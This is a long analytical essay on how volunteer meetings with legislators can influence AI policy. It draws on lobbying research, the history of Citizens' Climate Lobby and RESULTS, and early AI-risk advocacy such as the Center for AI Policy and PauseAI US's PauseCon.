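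Some evidence on face-to-face organising comes from local campaigns. Magee describes a trial in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents to campaign against alcohol sales to young people. In the communities randomly assigned to the campaign, police, shops and event sponsors changed their practices, and bars and shops became less likely to serve young people. A later trial in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma also reduced sales to young-looking buyers, by 18 percentage points. These campaigns lasted years and mostly targeted local institutions, so they are better evidence for sustained local organising than for a single day at the Capitol.

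Campaigns can run experiments themselves if they plan for it. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, describes one run by People's Vote, the British campaign for a second referendum on Brexit. In the summer of 2019, the campaign emailed a random four-fifths of 119,362 supporters whose MPs hadn't backed a referendum, asking them to write to their MP. Of those emailed, 3.4% used the campaign's online tool to do so, compared with 0.1% of the rest. That produced 3,344 extra emails to 346 MPs, or about ten each. Brexit was extremely prominent at the time, so prominence doesn't stop people from writing. But the campaign randomized supporters rather than MPs, so it had no comparison group of MPs and couldn't show whether the emails changed any votes.

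An AI campaign could avoid that mistake by taking the districts where it has a willing volunteer, drawing lots to decide which half get a meeting this session, and offering the others one in the next. It would then count cosponsors in both halves, including legislators whose offices refused to meet. If 5% of legislators would cosponsor a bill anyway and requesting a meeting raised that to 10%, the campaign would need about 860 offices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Congress has only 535 members, so a single lobby day in Washington would be too small, but several state legislatures considering similar bills could provide enough offices. The campaign would have to leave some sympathetic offices unvisited for a session, which organisers who are sure that visits work may find hard to accept.

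## Attention, public position, effort and vote as separate results

Cosponsors are easy to count, but a meeting can be useful without producing one, and a bill with many cosponsors can still die in committee. The experiments on legislators measured several results, including social media posts, cosponsorships and votes. The table lists six possible results, roughly in order from easiest to hardest for a campaign to get.

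| Result | What happens | How a campaign can check |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The legislator or a staffer learns about the issue | The office asks for more material, or the legislator brings up the subject unprompted |
| Public statement | The legislator takes a position | A dated post, speech or signature |
| Cosponsorship | The legislator joins another member's bill | The public list of cosponsors, with dates |
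| Effort in committee | The legislator speaks, proposes amendments or negotiates | Committee records, and staff interviews for private negotiations |
| Vote | The legislator votes for the bill | The recorded vote |
| Enacted law | Enough legislators agree, and the bill takes effect | The text of the law |

Voting for a bill takes much less work than steering it through a committee, but party leaders watch votes closely and most bills never reach a vote. Legislators can also vote for a bill without first taking a public position or working on it. Someone who first hears of a bill on the day of the vote may support it because their party does.

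A campaign needs to know what the legislator was doing before the meeting, whichever result it counts. The senator in the nurse's example had already asked a witness about chatbots, so another question about them wouldn't show that the nurse had changed anything.

### What statements and cosponsorships predict

*Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* reports that members of Congress routinely broke their promises on the environment, especially promises to protect it. A legislator who signs a statement about superintelligence could likewise vote against a law that imposes costs on AI companies.

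Cosponsoring a bill also takes little effort. Members don't need a new policy idea or staff time to draft the text, as *Reputation-Building Tactics in the Senate and House of Representatives* points out. Between 2000 and 2008, the average House member cosponsored 112 bills in each two-year Congress, and one cosponsored 425 (Laband and Seals 2014, *On the Importance of Inequality in Politics*).

Cosponsorship seems to bind members more than a promise does. In *Commitment and Consequences*, Bernhard and Sulkin (2013) studied House members who voted against bills they had cosponsored between 1989 and 2004. They argue that such reversals are rare because colleagues punish members who reverse by withholding support for those members' own bills, and their results fit that explanation.

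Legislators sometimes vote against bills they cosponsored. In May 2014, the House passed the USA Freedom Act, a surveillance bill, but 76 of its 152 cosponsors voted against it. Kirkland and Harden (2016) introduce their study of 46 state chambers and the House, *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, with this case. They found that legislators were most likely to abandon a bill when their party leaders and constituents wanted different things. Leaders may oppose the bill outright, or weaken it until its early supporters no longer want it. A volunteer who wins a cosponsor for an AI bill therefore has reason to check what the bill says by the time it reaches a vote.

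Cosponsorship is a better guide to what happens in committee. Laband and Seals summarise a 1997 study by Wilson and Young of bills introduced in 1985 and 1986. Bills were more likely to get some action in committee if they had more cosponsors or if a larger share of their cosponsors sat on that committee. But once the committee had sent a bill to the full House, that share no longer predicted whether it passed.

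Laband and Seals also analysed 6,301 House bills from 2009 and 2010. Each extra cosponsor from the committee handling a bill was associated with a rise in the bill's chance of leaving committee from 10% to 16%. Fifty extra cosponsors from elsewhere in the House were associated with a fall from 10% to 5%. The chance couldn't keep rising by six points per member for long, and neither association establishes a cause. Committee members may sign bills they already expect to move, and sponsors of stuck bills have more reason to collect signatures. Still, the nurse was probably right to value a senator on the Commerce Committee.

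In the House of 1993 and 1994, members at both political extremes were more likely than moderates to be among a bill's first cosponsors, though the difference shrank later. This suggests that members cosponsor partly to inform colleagues about a bill, not only to please voters. A campaign that quickly wins ten cosponsors from one wing of a party may still be far from a majority.

The House has one procedure that depends only on the number of cosponsors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025), a bill that keeps at least 290 cosponsors for a total of 25 legislative days can go on a special calendar. The Speaker must schedule at least one measure from that calendar in most weeks when the House meets. But 290 is two-thirds of the House, and bills with any cosponsors averaged 22 in Laband and Seals's data.

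Cosponsors may also help get a bill reintroduced in the next Congress. *Getting Support from your Colleagues*, which covers House bills introduced from 2003 to 2019, found that members were more likely to reintroduce bills with more cosponsors, and that they most valued cosponsors from their own party and the relevant committee. If the same is true in the Senate, a cosponsor the nurse wins in late 2026 could still be useful after the bill lapses in January.

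A bill that seems to have failed may become law as part of another one. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* estimates that such bills account for about half of all enactments. A campaign that tracks only its own bill's number could miss that the bill's contents became law.

### Effort in committee

Outsiders may find it easier to affect how hard a legislator works on an issue than how the legislator votes. Hall and Wayman made this argument about campaign contributions in *Buying Time* (1990). Researchers had found little evidence that contributions changed votes in Congress, where a member's party, ideology and past record leave little room to vote differently. Members have more freedom in how they spend their time, and fewer people notice how they spend it.

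Hall and Wayman tested this on three House committees that considered bills on milk prices, job training and natural gas between 1982 and 1984, according to *Buying Time*, Knowt's study notes on their article. They scored each member's participation using six activities: attending, voting, speaking, proposing amendments, helping to write the bill and negotiating behind the scenes. Contributions to likely supporters were associated with more participation. For the milk and job training bills, going from the lowest to the highest value on a measure combining money and sympathy increased a member's participation by about a quarter of the scale.

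Donors may give to members they expect to be active anyway. Hall and Wayman adjusted for this statistically but couldn't rule it out. Their result also concerns money, which volunteers don't bring. Hall and Wayman found that members responded more to organised businesses in their districts than to unorganised voters, even when the voters had strong views on a prominent issue. A lobby day organises some of those voters, but nobody has shown that this makes members as responsive to them as to businesses.

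### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists often visit allies, whose minds they don't need to change. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by treating lobbying as free help with work the legislator already wants to do. Their argument has five premises:

1. Legislators have to work to influence policy. They draft bills, negotiate and win over colleagues. Voting is the exception, because it takes little effort.
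2. An office has limited staff, time and information.
3. Each legislator wants progress on several issues at once, so time spent on AI is time taken from something else.
4. Legislators care about some issues more than others and divide their time accordingly.
5. Lobbyists specialise, so they know more about their issue than the office does and have more time for it.

A lobbyist can therefore get more done by helping a busy ally than by arguing with an opponent. Research, draft text or news of how colleagues plan to vote lets the ally do more without changing their mind. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to favour their strongest allies and those best placed to get results, such as committee leaders.

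The form of the help matters too. With a "simple grant", the office gets the help whatever it does next, as when someone hands over a finished speech. With a "matching grant", the help grows with the time the office puts in itself, as when a lobbyist works with a staffer on an amendment. Suppose an hour's work achieves the same amount on any issue. For a small amount of help, Hall and Deardorff's equations then give the extra work on AI for each hour of help:

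Simple grant: s

Matching grant: s + σ × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of its time the office already spends on AI, and σ (sigma) measures how readily the office shifts time between issues when progress on one becomes easier.

If an office spends 10% of its time on AI, ten hours of help given as a simple grant produces only one extra hour of work on AI, because the office moves nine of the hours it saves to other issues. Given as a matching grant, the same help produces 5.5 extra hours if σ is 0.5, and 14.5 if σ is 1.5, because the office then adds 4.5 hours of its own. Nobody knows σ for a real office, but the comparison gives volunteers a reason to prefer help that requires the office to contribute over unconditional help. For example, they could offer to find local speakers if the legislator hosts a public meeting on AI.

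The model fits lobbyists' habits well, but Hall and Deardorff built it to explain those habits, so the fit is weak evidence for the model. They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, and expect this when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They think these three conditions seldom occur together.

### What untrained volunteers can offer

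The fifth premise is the one that doesn't hold for volunteers, because most of them can't write an amendment or tell an office how its colleagues will vote. But they can supply local evidence, which staffers say they want and rarely get. For example, a nurse can find out which hospital departments already use AI, and the office can use that information in a speech or a question to a witness.

Volunteers can also give a legislator political cover, which is a reason the legislator can give to colleagues, donors or party leaders who object to the legislator's actions. The member of the European Parliament who told PauseAI that she couldn't act without public support was asking for this. A private meeting provides only a little cover. Visitors provide more if they let the legislator quote them, or if they write to a local newspaper to thank the legislator for taking a public stand.

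The third kind of help is a reason to spend time on AI. Hall and Deardorff imagine parents who start to worry about air pollution after a campaign explains how it affects children with asthma. They expect the parents' concern to affect legislators differently:

- A legislator who already favours cleaner air works harder for it.
- A firm opponent still votes no, but does less to fight the bill because voters may later connect any harm to them.
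- A legislator near the middle may change sides.

A campaign that counted only votes would miss the first two effects. But all three effects are hypotheses, and Hall and Deardorff expect them only if the concerned voters seem numerous and strongly motivated.

### When a meeting is most likely to matter

The research suggests six conditions that make a meeting more likely to have an effect. Some have much better support than others.

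| Condition | Why it should help | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is new | The legislator has no record to defend | Mostly theory. Experiments on obscure bills had mixed results |
| The parties have no settled line | Supporting the visitors doesn't mean defying party leaders | Indirect evidence from cosponsors who abandon bills |
| The legislator is undecided or sympathetic | An undecided member can change sides, and a sympathetic one can work harder | Theory for undecided members. Some evidence for sympathetic ones |
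| The legislator sits on the relevant committee | They can act before the bill's content is settled | Correlations from House bills |
| The request is specific | The office knows what to do, and the visitors can check whether it did | Theory and practitioners' advice |
| The visitors come back | A bill needs work at several stages | Theory and practitioners' advice |

Party also matters before a vote. In a study of the Texas legislature, Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer (2023) argue that legislators consider the party mix of a bill's existing cosponsors when deciding whether to join. Volunteers in districts held by different parties could therefore help each other by getting one early cosponsor from each party.

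Some of the evidence on sympathetic members comes from the American right. In 2011, the Tea Party movement asked Republicans in Congress to sign a pledge on government debt. *Tea and Sympathy* (2014) attributes the signatures to both grassroots pressure and members' existing agreement with the movement.

Hall and Deardorff's three conditions for changing a legislator's mind before a vote can conflict. When an issue is new, a vote may be years away, so two of the three are probably missing. Early meetings should therefore influence statements, cosponsorships and committee work more than votes.

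### Two invented cases

Elena Ruiz is a state representative on her chamber's technology committee. A new bill would make AI developers report serious accidents to the state. Neither party has taken a position on it, and Ruiz hasn't heard of it. Four constituents, led by a man who manages ambulance dispatchers, meet her aide. They ask that Ruiz press the committee's chair for a hearing, and offer to find two local witnesses if she gets one. Three weeks later they return with the witnesses' names.

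All six conditions hold here. A professional lobbyist following Hall and Deardorff's model would still probably go to the bill's sponsor or the committee's chair, since Ruiz might waste the help. But constituents can't choose their legislator the way a lobbyist can. These four can realistically hope for a hearing, a question from Ruiz and perhaps a cosponsorship. The bill could still die, so its fate would be a poor measure of the meeting. If there is a hearing, the campaign can check what Ruiz said there and compare her with committee members nobody visited, though one comparison would prove little.

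Tom Hughes is a backbencher, a legislator with no post in the government or his party's leadership. His party governs with a majority of 90, and tomorrow it will whip its members to vote against an opposition amendment that would require AI developers to get a licence. Six constituents ask him to vote for it. He privately agrees with them, and their request is specific, but the other conditions are missing. His party could penalise him for voting for the amendment, and his vote couldn't change the result because 46 of the government's members would have to switch sides for it to pass.

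The visitors would do better to ask Hughes to speak in the debate, or to write to the minister before the government drafts its own AI bill. Either would use his sympathy without requiring him to defy the whip. If he writes to the minister and then votes with his party, the campaign should count the letter as effort and shouldn't tell supporters that it has won his vote.

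## Citizens' Climate Lobby as a precedent

Campaigns on AI risk are too young to show what many years of constituent meetings can achieve. Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American group that Marshall Saunders founded in 2007, has a longer record. Its volunteers have held lobby days in Washington since 2010, and for most of that time their main request was a fee on carbon with the revenue returned to households. Congress has never voted on the bill they supported.

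### From RESULTS to Citizens' Climate Lobby

The group's method comes from RESULTS, an anti-poverty lobby that Sam Harris (later Daley-Harris), a former music teacher, started in Los Angeles in 1980. In the early 1990s, Harris explained its origins to Carla Cole, a RESULTS volunteer who wrote for the magazine In Context. He had asked 7,000 high school students to name their member of Congress, and only 200 could. RESULTS began with small groups that met in living rooms to write to Congress, and it had no paid staff for more than four years.

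The volunteers worked out a routine by trial and error. They joined a monthly conference call with a guest expert, learned to turn a short article into a two-minute talk, and practised phoning newspaper editorial writers, who might give them only sixty seconds. In 1987 they prompted 100 editorials in favour of small loans for the very poor.

RESULTS volunteers mostly asked for more money for particular programmes. Harris claims that they played a central part in doubling a fund for child health in poor countries to $75 million in 1986, and that the fund reached $200 million a few years later. RESULTS now says its volunteers have secured billions of dollars since 1980. These are the group's own claims, and they don't show how much Congress would have spent without the lobbying.

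Harris acknowledged that with this method RESULTS could count on winning $10 million or $25 million at a time, but hit "brick walls" when it tried for more substantive change. Its organisers spent almost two years studying mass movements, then arranged candlelight vigils in 75 countries before a UN summit on children.

Saunders lobbied as a RESULTS volunteer for 17 years, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby. In *History and hope from CCL's founder*, Saunders describes giving a talk on climate change to thirteen people at a California retirement home, where two women got him to promise a workshop. Twenty-nine people came to it and formed three groups. Harris started coaching the new organisation three months before its launch, according to the Aspen Institute's *A Master Class in Developing Effective Grassroots Engagement*.

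The volunteers had a lobbying method before they settled on one policy. They lobbied for state limits on car exhaust, then for local building codes, then for cap and trade, a system in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. When Representative Bob Filner asked six or seven of them to explain cap and trade, they couldn't, and they left a video instead. In January 2009 they adopted "carbon fee and dividend", which a volunteer could explain in two sentences. The government would charge fossil-fuel producers and importers for the carbon in their fuel, then pay the money out to households.

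### How the model works

Citizens' Climate Lobby organises its volunteers into local chapters and aims to have active members in every congressional district. In 2014 the group had nearly 200 chapters covering 359 of the 435 districts, according to Rachel's Network (2014), an organisation of women who fund environmental work. Winchester, in *10 years of incredible growth*, counted 437 active chapters worldwide by 2017. Chapters meet every month and listen to a national call with a guest speaker. According to the group's *Joy, Culture, and Community Building With Your Chapter*, the meetings are meant for volunteers to educate themselves, get inspired, practise, and take action.

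Between lobby days, chapters write to local newspapers and seek endorsements from businesses, churches and councils. A volunteer called a liaison maintains the relationship with each legislator, so someone is already responsible for the follow-up that a single lobby day doesn't provide.

Citizens' Climate Lobby spends the two days before its lobby day training volunteers. *CCL 2015*, a report on that year's conference, states that more than 900 people received a total of 9,450 hours of instruction, or about ten hours each. Around 70 volunteers played members of Congress so that beginners could practise. The operation also needed paid staff, one of whom assigned more than 800 volunteers to more than 500 meetings.

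Everyone in a meeting has a job. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Lobby Team Role Descriptions* assigns these among others, and one person may take several:

- The leader runs the meeting and assigns the other roles beforehand.
- The appreciator thanks the legislator for something they recently did.
- The time monitor asks how long the meeting can last, and tries to keep the volunteers' share of the talking to half.
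- The asker, ideally a constituent who knows the bill well, makes the main request and leaves a single page about it.
- The notetaker records what the office said and files it online the same day.
- One volunteer sends a thank-you card and any material the office wanted.

Under the rule about appreciation, volunteers are not supposed to lobby a politician if they can find nothing to admire in that person. *CCL 2015* quotes a volunteer, Margaret Bullitt-Jonas, who was dismayed to learn this. Bullitt-Jonas searched the record of a legislator with opposing views on climate and found years of work for disabled Americans. The rule makes volunteers research the person they are about to meet, and it helps the group keep meeting legislators who disagree with it.

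The group meets with many offices in both parties. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Lobby day stats and photos* (2023) reports 436 meetings on one day in June 2023, including 160 with House Republicans' offices, 182 with House Democrats' and 94 in the Senate. If each meeting was with a different office, volunteers reached about four-fifths of Congress.

They also seem to have met unusually senior people. *What did CCL learn by lobbying Congress in 2019?* (Winchester, 2019) reports that a representative or senator attended 24% of the 528 meetings held in June 2019, up from 16% a year earlier. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, the member of Congress attended only about 5% of the meetings that constituents got. The comparison is rough, because the climate volunteers visited in person and could follow up as often as they liked, but it suggests that an established group can get much better access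 than a first-time visitor should expect.

Staff in Washington read the notes from all 528 meetings and tracked 77 topics. They found that 28% of offices asked how the government would pay out the dividend, so volunteers could bring a study on that question to their next meetings. A group that lobbies on AI could do the same with a shared form and a few days' work. It would then know which objections offices raise, instead of guessing from what one memorable staffer said.

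### The carbon dividend bill

The first visible result was the House Climate Solutions Caucus. Green Energy Times' *Climate Activity That Makes a Difference* (2017) reports that the volunteers worked with members of Congress to create this bipartisan group in the mid-2010s. One of its chairs, the Florida Republican Carlos Curbelo, introduced a climate bill in July 2018. WRI's *Bipartisan US Climate Change Bill Aims to Cut Emissions by 90 Percent* calls it the first from a Republican in a decade. Curbelo lost the next election and many other caucus members lost or retired, which ended relationships that volunteers had spent years building.

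That November, Representative Ted Deutch, a Democrat, introduced the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, with three Republicans among its first supporters. Its carbon fee would start at $15 a ton and rise by $10 a year. Senator Chris Coons and Senator Jeff Flake, a Republican, introduced a Senate version in December (Coons, 2018). Citizens' Climate Lobby said at the time that its volunteers had held more than 3,000 meetings with representatives and senators during that Congress to ask for this kind of law.

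Representatives reintroduced the House bill in each of the next three Congresses. The cosponsor counts below come from LegiScan's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2018* (2018), ProPublica's *H.R.763* (2019), ProPublica's *H.R.2307* (2021) and AIP's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act* (2023).

| Congress | Introduced in the House | Democratic cosponsors | Republican cosponsors |
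|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 27 November 2018 | 6 | 3 |
| 116th (2019–20) | 24 January 2019 | 85 | 1 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 1 April 2021 | 95 | 0 |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27 September 2023 | 32 | 0 |

None of the four versions got past referral to committees. The last recorded step for the 2023 bill was a referral to two more subcommittees in December 2024, days before it lapsed, according to Congress Docket's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2023* (2023). *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* (Windorf and Ye, February 2026) reviews the following Congress and describes five broad proposals to price carbon, and the carbon dividend bill isn't one of them.

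The jump from nine cosponsors to 86 may overstate the growth in support, because the first version had only about five weeks to collect any. Even at its height, the bill had the support of fewer than half the members it needed to pass the House.

It is hard to say how much of that support the volunteers produced. When seven more representatives signed in April 2021, Citizens' Climate Lobby said in its *Weekly Briefing* (2021) that they had done so "primarily because of the lobbying efforts" of its volunteers. It reported that volunteers had sent 6,880 messages, but that number doesn't show why anyone signed. But when Representative Denny Heck cosponsored the 2019 bill, the volunteer liaison to his office said the chapter had known "from the outset" that he was receptive to carbon pricing (Citizens' Climate Lobby, *More Cosponsors For Energy Innovation Act*). About half of the 2019 cosponsors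 had also backed the Green New Deal, a far larger Democratic climate plan, so many of them needed little persuading.

Even the June 2019 lobby day, which should have been the best chance to see an effect, doesn't show how many cosponsors the visits won, if any. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *1,500 climate advocates press Congress for price on carbon* (2019) says volunteers had appointments with 529 offices, and that 46 House members had signed on to the carbon-pricing bill by then. About 40 more joined before the Congress ended. But the appointments covered nearly every office in Congress, leaving too few unvisited offices to compare with the visited ones.

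The pattern by party is clearer. So few offices were left out that almost every House Republican's office must have had an appointment that June, yet only one Republican cosponsored the bill. In 2015, volunteers had come home from Republican offices believing that opinion was moving. *CCL 2015* says staff in one office after another told them that they accepted the science and wanted to discuss solutions. The staff may have meant it, but a Republican office risks very little by accepting climate science in a private meeting and could risk a lot by putting the member's name to a carbon fee.

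### The climate law that passed

In 2021 Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers of Congress and planned to pass much of their programme through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Citizens' Climate Lobby tried to get its carbon fee included. More than 2,900 people attended an online conference that June on getting a carbon price "over the finish line", then held hundreds of virtual meetings with Congress, according to the group's *Citizens' Climate 2021 Annual Report* (2022).

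The resulting law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied mainly on tax credits and grants for clean energy. Its closest provision to a carbon fee was a charge on methane emissions. The volunteers had picked the right moment and procedure, and had asked the people writing the law for climate action, but Congress left out the carbon fee, which was their main request. They may have helped to keep any climate measures in the package, though nobody has shown that they did.

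Giving Green's *Evergreen Collaborative*, an assessment for climate donors, credits another group, Evergreen, with successfully advocating for many things that went into the law, including the tax credits and a "green bank" to finance clean energy. That judgement isn't proof of influence either. But Evergreen asked for policies that Congress was ready to pass, which can be difficult for a group committed to one policy.

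The 2022 law has since lost much of its force. According to Windorf and Ye, Congress cancelled the rule for collecting the methane charge in March 2025, before anyone had paid the charge, and in July delayed it until 2034. The July law also eliminated clean energy tax credits, as SEEC's *Democratic House bill aims to overturn Trump electricity policies* (2026) notes. Earlier in 2025, conservative volunteers had asked Republican offices to preserve those credits, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Weekly Briefing*.

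One party passed the law alone, and the other undid much of it within three years. Supporters of the group's approach can take some comfort from this, because patient work with both parties is meant to avoid such reversals. But the subsidies did operate for a time, unlike the carbon fee, which has never taken effect.

### What outside assessors have said

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, assessed Citizens' Climate Lobby before 2017 and called it one of the most promising climate advocacy organisations it had looked at. When asked how it would use more money, the group said it could use up to $1,209,000, mainly for new staff. The praise was a forecast, since it came before the first carbon dividend bill existed, and it has turned out badly so far on the group's main policy request.

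Giving Green (2021) was more cautious about policy advocacy in general. It declined to rank the organisations it assessed because the chain from activism to lower emissions is long and complicated, and because it was unclear which approach to changing policy works best. That doubt applies at least as strongly to AI, where campaigners have no outcome like emissions to measure.

Academics have mostly commented on what the model does for citizens. Harry Boyte, who studies civic organising, wrote in HuffPost's *Reclaiming Our Democracy* that RESULTS showed an "extraordinary capacity for action" and had been highly successful against global poverty. Boyte was preparing for a public conversation with Daley-Harris at the time, and did not compare these results with what would have happened without RESULTS.

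An admirer of RESULTS who wrote editorials in the 1980s recalls in the National Catholic Reporter that Representative Tony Hall called it the most effective lobby in Congress "pound for pound". The writer couldn't say whether those editorials had changed any member's mind. Hall's opinion carries some weight because legislators see many lobbies at work, but he also sat on the House's hunger committee and shared RESULTS's goals.

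These assessments rest on interviews, experience and informed judgement. None of them compares legislators the volunteers met with similar ones they didn't.

### Fewer volunteers and different asks

Citizens' Climate Lobby still brings hundreds of people to Washington, though about half as many as in 2019. The number of offices visited in 2014 comes from WHYY's *Climate lobbying group ramping up for Paris 2015*. The later figures come from the group's own announcements, including *Volunteer climate lobbyists hold 436 meetings in one busy day* (2023), Neira's *See our Summer Conference through social posts*, and *750+ grassroots volunteers visit Capitol Hill in support of climate action* (2026).

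| Lobby day | Volunteers | Meetings | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | 106 in the whole year | Carbon fee and dividend |
| June 2014 | 600 | 500 offices | Carbon fee and dividend |
| June 2015 | More than 800 | More than 500 | Carbon fee and dividend |
| June 2019 | About 1,500 | 528 | The carbon dividend bill |
| June 2023 | 895 at the conference | 436 | Permits for energy projects, carbon charges on imports |
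| July 2025 | More than 800 | 402 | Clean energy funding and tax credits, permits |
| July 2026 | More than 750 | More than 400 | Permits, forests and wildfire |

The group doesn't say how many of these lobby meetings included a constituent. It tells teams to give constituents priority "wherever possible", which implies that some attendees live elsewhere. The lobby day also accounts for only some of the year's meetings. Volunteers held 1,387 in all of 2016, and 1,090 in 2023 according to another Citizens' Climate Lobby *Weekly Briefing*.

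The change in the last column matters more than the fall in attendance. By 2023 the volunteers had moved from a single sweeping policy, a rising price on all fossil fuels, to several smaller ones with some hope of support from both parties, including faster permits for power lines and better forest management. These could each do some good, but they are much narrower than the original policy.

The group also makes modest claims for its recent work. After the 2025 lobby day, Winchester (2025), in *Weekly Briefing*, pointed to at least ten legislators who had posted about the visits on social media. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby, Jennifer Tyler, who runs its government affairs, told volunteers that autumn that their advocacy was working and that they were "changing the tone of the climate conversation in Congress". A friendly post shows that a legislator noticed a visit and didn't mind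 being seen with the visitors, but it doesn't commit the legislator to do anything.

By January 2026, Citizens' Climate Lobby had an interim executive director and a new strategic plan. That month it introduced another training programme in building relationships with congressional offices, according to its *Monthly Speakers*. Its leaders evidently still think relationships are the right thing to invest in.

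### What AI campaigns could copy

Any campaign can use much of the Citizens' Climate Lobby model, including setting up chapters, appointing a liaison for each legislator, assigning roles in meetings and keeping good notes. These practices require few resources, and several address complaints from congressional staffers, such as that visitors know nothing of the member's record. An AI group could adopt them without first deciding whether the climate campaign succeeded.

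Whether to copy the whole strategy depends on why the carbon fee failed. The argument for copying it is that the fee was the problem, rather than the method. RESULTS used nearly the same method as Citizens' Climate Lobby, but asked for fairly small sums for programmes that few people would openly oppose, and the sums grew. Citizens' Climate Lobby asked Congress to raise the price of fuel that almost every voter buys, on an issue where the parties had already taken sides. The parties' positions on AI are less settled. Volunteers who asked for more money for government testing of AI systems would be making the kind of request that RESULTS says it has won many times, and each win might make an office more willing to hear the next request.

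The argument against copying Citizens' Climate Lobby is that its volunteers couldn't get a bill out of committee even with training, a clear request, access to nearly every office and a member of Congress present at almost a quarter of their meetings. A newer and smaller group has little reason to expect more from the same approach. Many AI volunteers care most about an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which is much more like the carbon fee than a child health budget. It would cost some very rich companies a great deal, and it needs the agreement of other governments. Harris had already found that the method stalled on requests about this difficult.

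Both arguments have some force. The record gives a campaign some reason to try the RESULTS method on modest spending requests, but much less reason to expect that friendly meetings alone will win a halt.

Time is the harder problem. The climate volunteers adopted the carbon fee almost ten years before the first version of their bill, and eight more years have passed without a law. An AI campaign may be able to skip most of the wait for a bill, because members of Congress have already introduced bills on advanced AI, but it can't count on passing one any faster. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect, a campaign that follows the climate group's example could run out of time before the first committee vote.

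The friendliness may also slow progress. An office can enjoy courteous visits for years without signing anything, and a volunteer whose role is to show appreciation gives it no reason to hurry. Volunteers could stay courteous but ask for a decision by a particular date. People outside the meetings, such as local newspapers or other campaigns, could also make inaction uncomfortable. Harris's organisation turned to editorials and vigils partly because private lobbying wasn't enough.

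*CCL 2015* praises "the power of patience" and rightly warns that giving up makes success impossible, but patience also makes a failing plan hard to recognise. The same report called the carbon fee "an idea whose time has come" three years before there was a bill and eight years before the volunteers were lobbying mainly for other things. A campaign on AI could decide at the start what it expects by the end of one Congress, such as a cosponsor from each party on the committee that handles the bill, and agree to change its main ask if it falls short.

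## Volunteer meetings in Congress and state capitals

Campaigners on AI risk have been visiting Congress for about three years, compared with sixteen years for Citizens' Climate Lobby. Paid staff held most of the counted meetings. The best-documented volunteer lobby day, PauseCon, took place in April 2026. Five months later, a resignation at Anthropic alarmed Congress so much that it is now hard to tell what the earlier visits achieved.

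### The first meetings, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI systems, started in June 2023 with four volunteers. None of them had political experience, according to Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director. The center hired its first professionals that winter, and many of the volunteers left soon after.

By spring 2025 the centre, which averaged about six full-time staff, had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe says they met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in just under two years is about 50 a quarter, so he must mean a few dozen important staffers rather than the assistant who covers AI in each of Congress's 535 offices.

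De Simone started lobbying in Washington for PauseAI US in August 2024, and by late that year he had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties. These were staff briefings, since he went as the group's organiser and chose offices for their influence over AI policy, favouring members of the science and commerce committees and the House's AI task force.

De Simone found that he was often the first person to mention loss of control to an office. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could be catastrophic. An office that hasn't heard of the danger can't have much idea what its voters think about it. These visits mostly introduced the subject, which a well-prepared expert can do at least as well as a constituent.

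Volunteers had few organised chances to visit Washington in 2025. In February the centre brought 14 university AI safety teams to Capitol Hill for a "demo day" to show staffers AI's risks. Representative Bill Foster came for half an hour. The teams were from all over the country and showed their exhibits to whoever walked in, so the event was better suited to teaching staffers about AI than to telling any one office about its voters. In March, PauseAI US held an online workshop, which *Nationwide Action Workshop* (De Simone, 2025) advertised to Americans who wanted to learn how to contact Congress. There is no sign that the group held an in-person lobby day that year.

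The centre was planning a larger day of action and hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in autumn 2025. Its student network had grown to 25 colleges, and it was trying to recruit through national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. Green-Lowe thought a single student group could seem naive, and firefighters would have been harder to dismiss. But the centre couldn't get money from its usual donors, and he announced that it would have to close within 30 days unless others funded it. The day of action does not appear to have taken place.

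Green-Lowe's appeal for donations is also the main account of what the 406 meetings achieved. He reports that three senior members' offices accepted the centre's edits to their AI bills, such as giving a safety office more power. None of those bills passed, and he doesn't name the offices. Several offices also invited the centre to suggest safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it sent in fifteen.

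One of his examples suggests that volunteers could easily help by endorsing bills, which a local group can do without knowing how to draft one. A 2024 bill would have spent $5 million on helping laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. The centre was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Green-Lowe thinks members of Congress conclude from a short list of endorsements that experts don't take a risk seriously.

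He also concedes that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because an office finds it easier to humour visitors than offend them. He puts more weight on repeat meetings with senior staff and offices that call the centre for advice. This standard is useful for volunteers because a pleasant first meeting doesn't meet it.

### PauseCon

PauseAI US billed PauseCon as its first nationwide conference on lobbying. It ran from Saturday 11 April to Tuesday 14 April 2026. Participants made signs, heard from local organisers and took a lobbying workshop, then visited offices on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday afternoon they also demonstrated for two hours on the Capitol's west lawn, under a police permit held by PauseAI US.

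Some participants came from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. One organiser described following up with his representative's office for weeks until he won it over. Another had handed out information to people queuing for a music festival, and several listeners planned to do the same.

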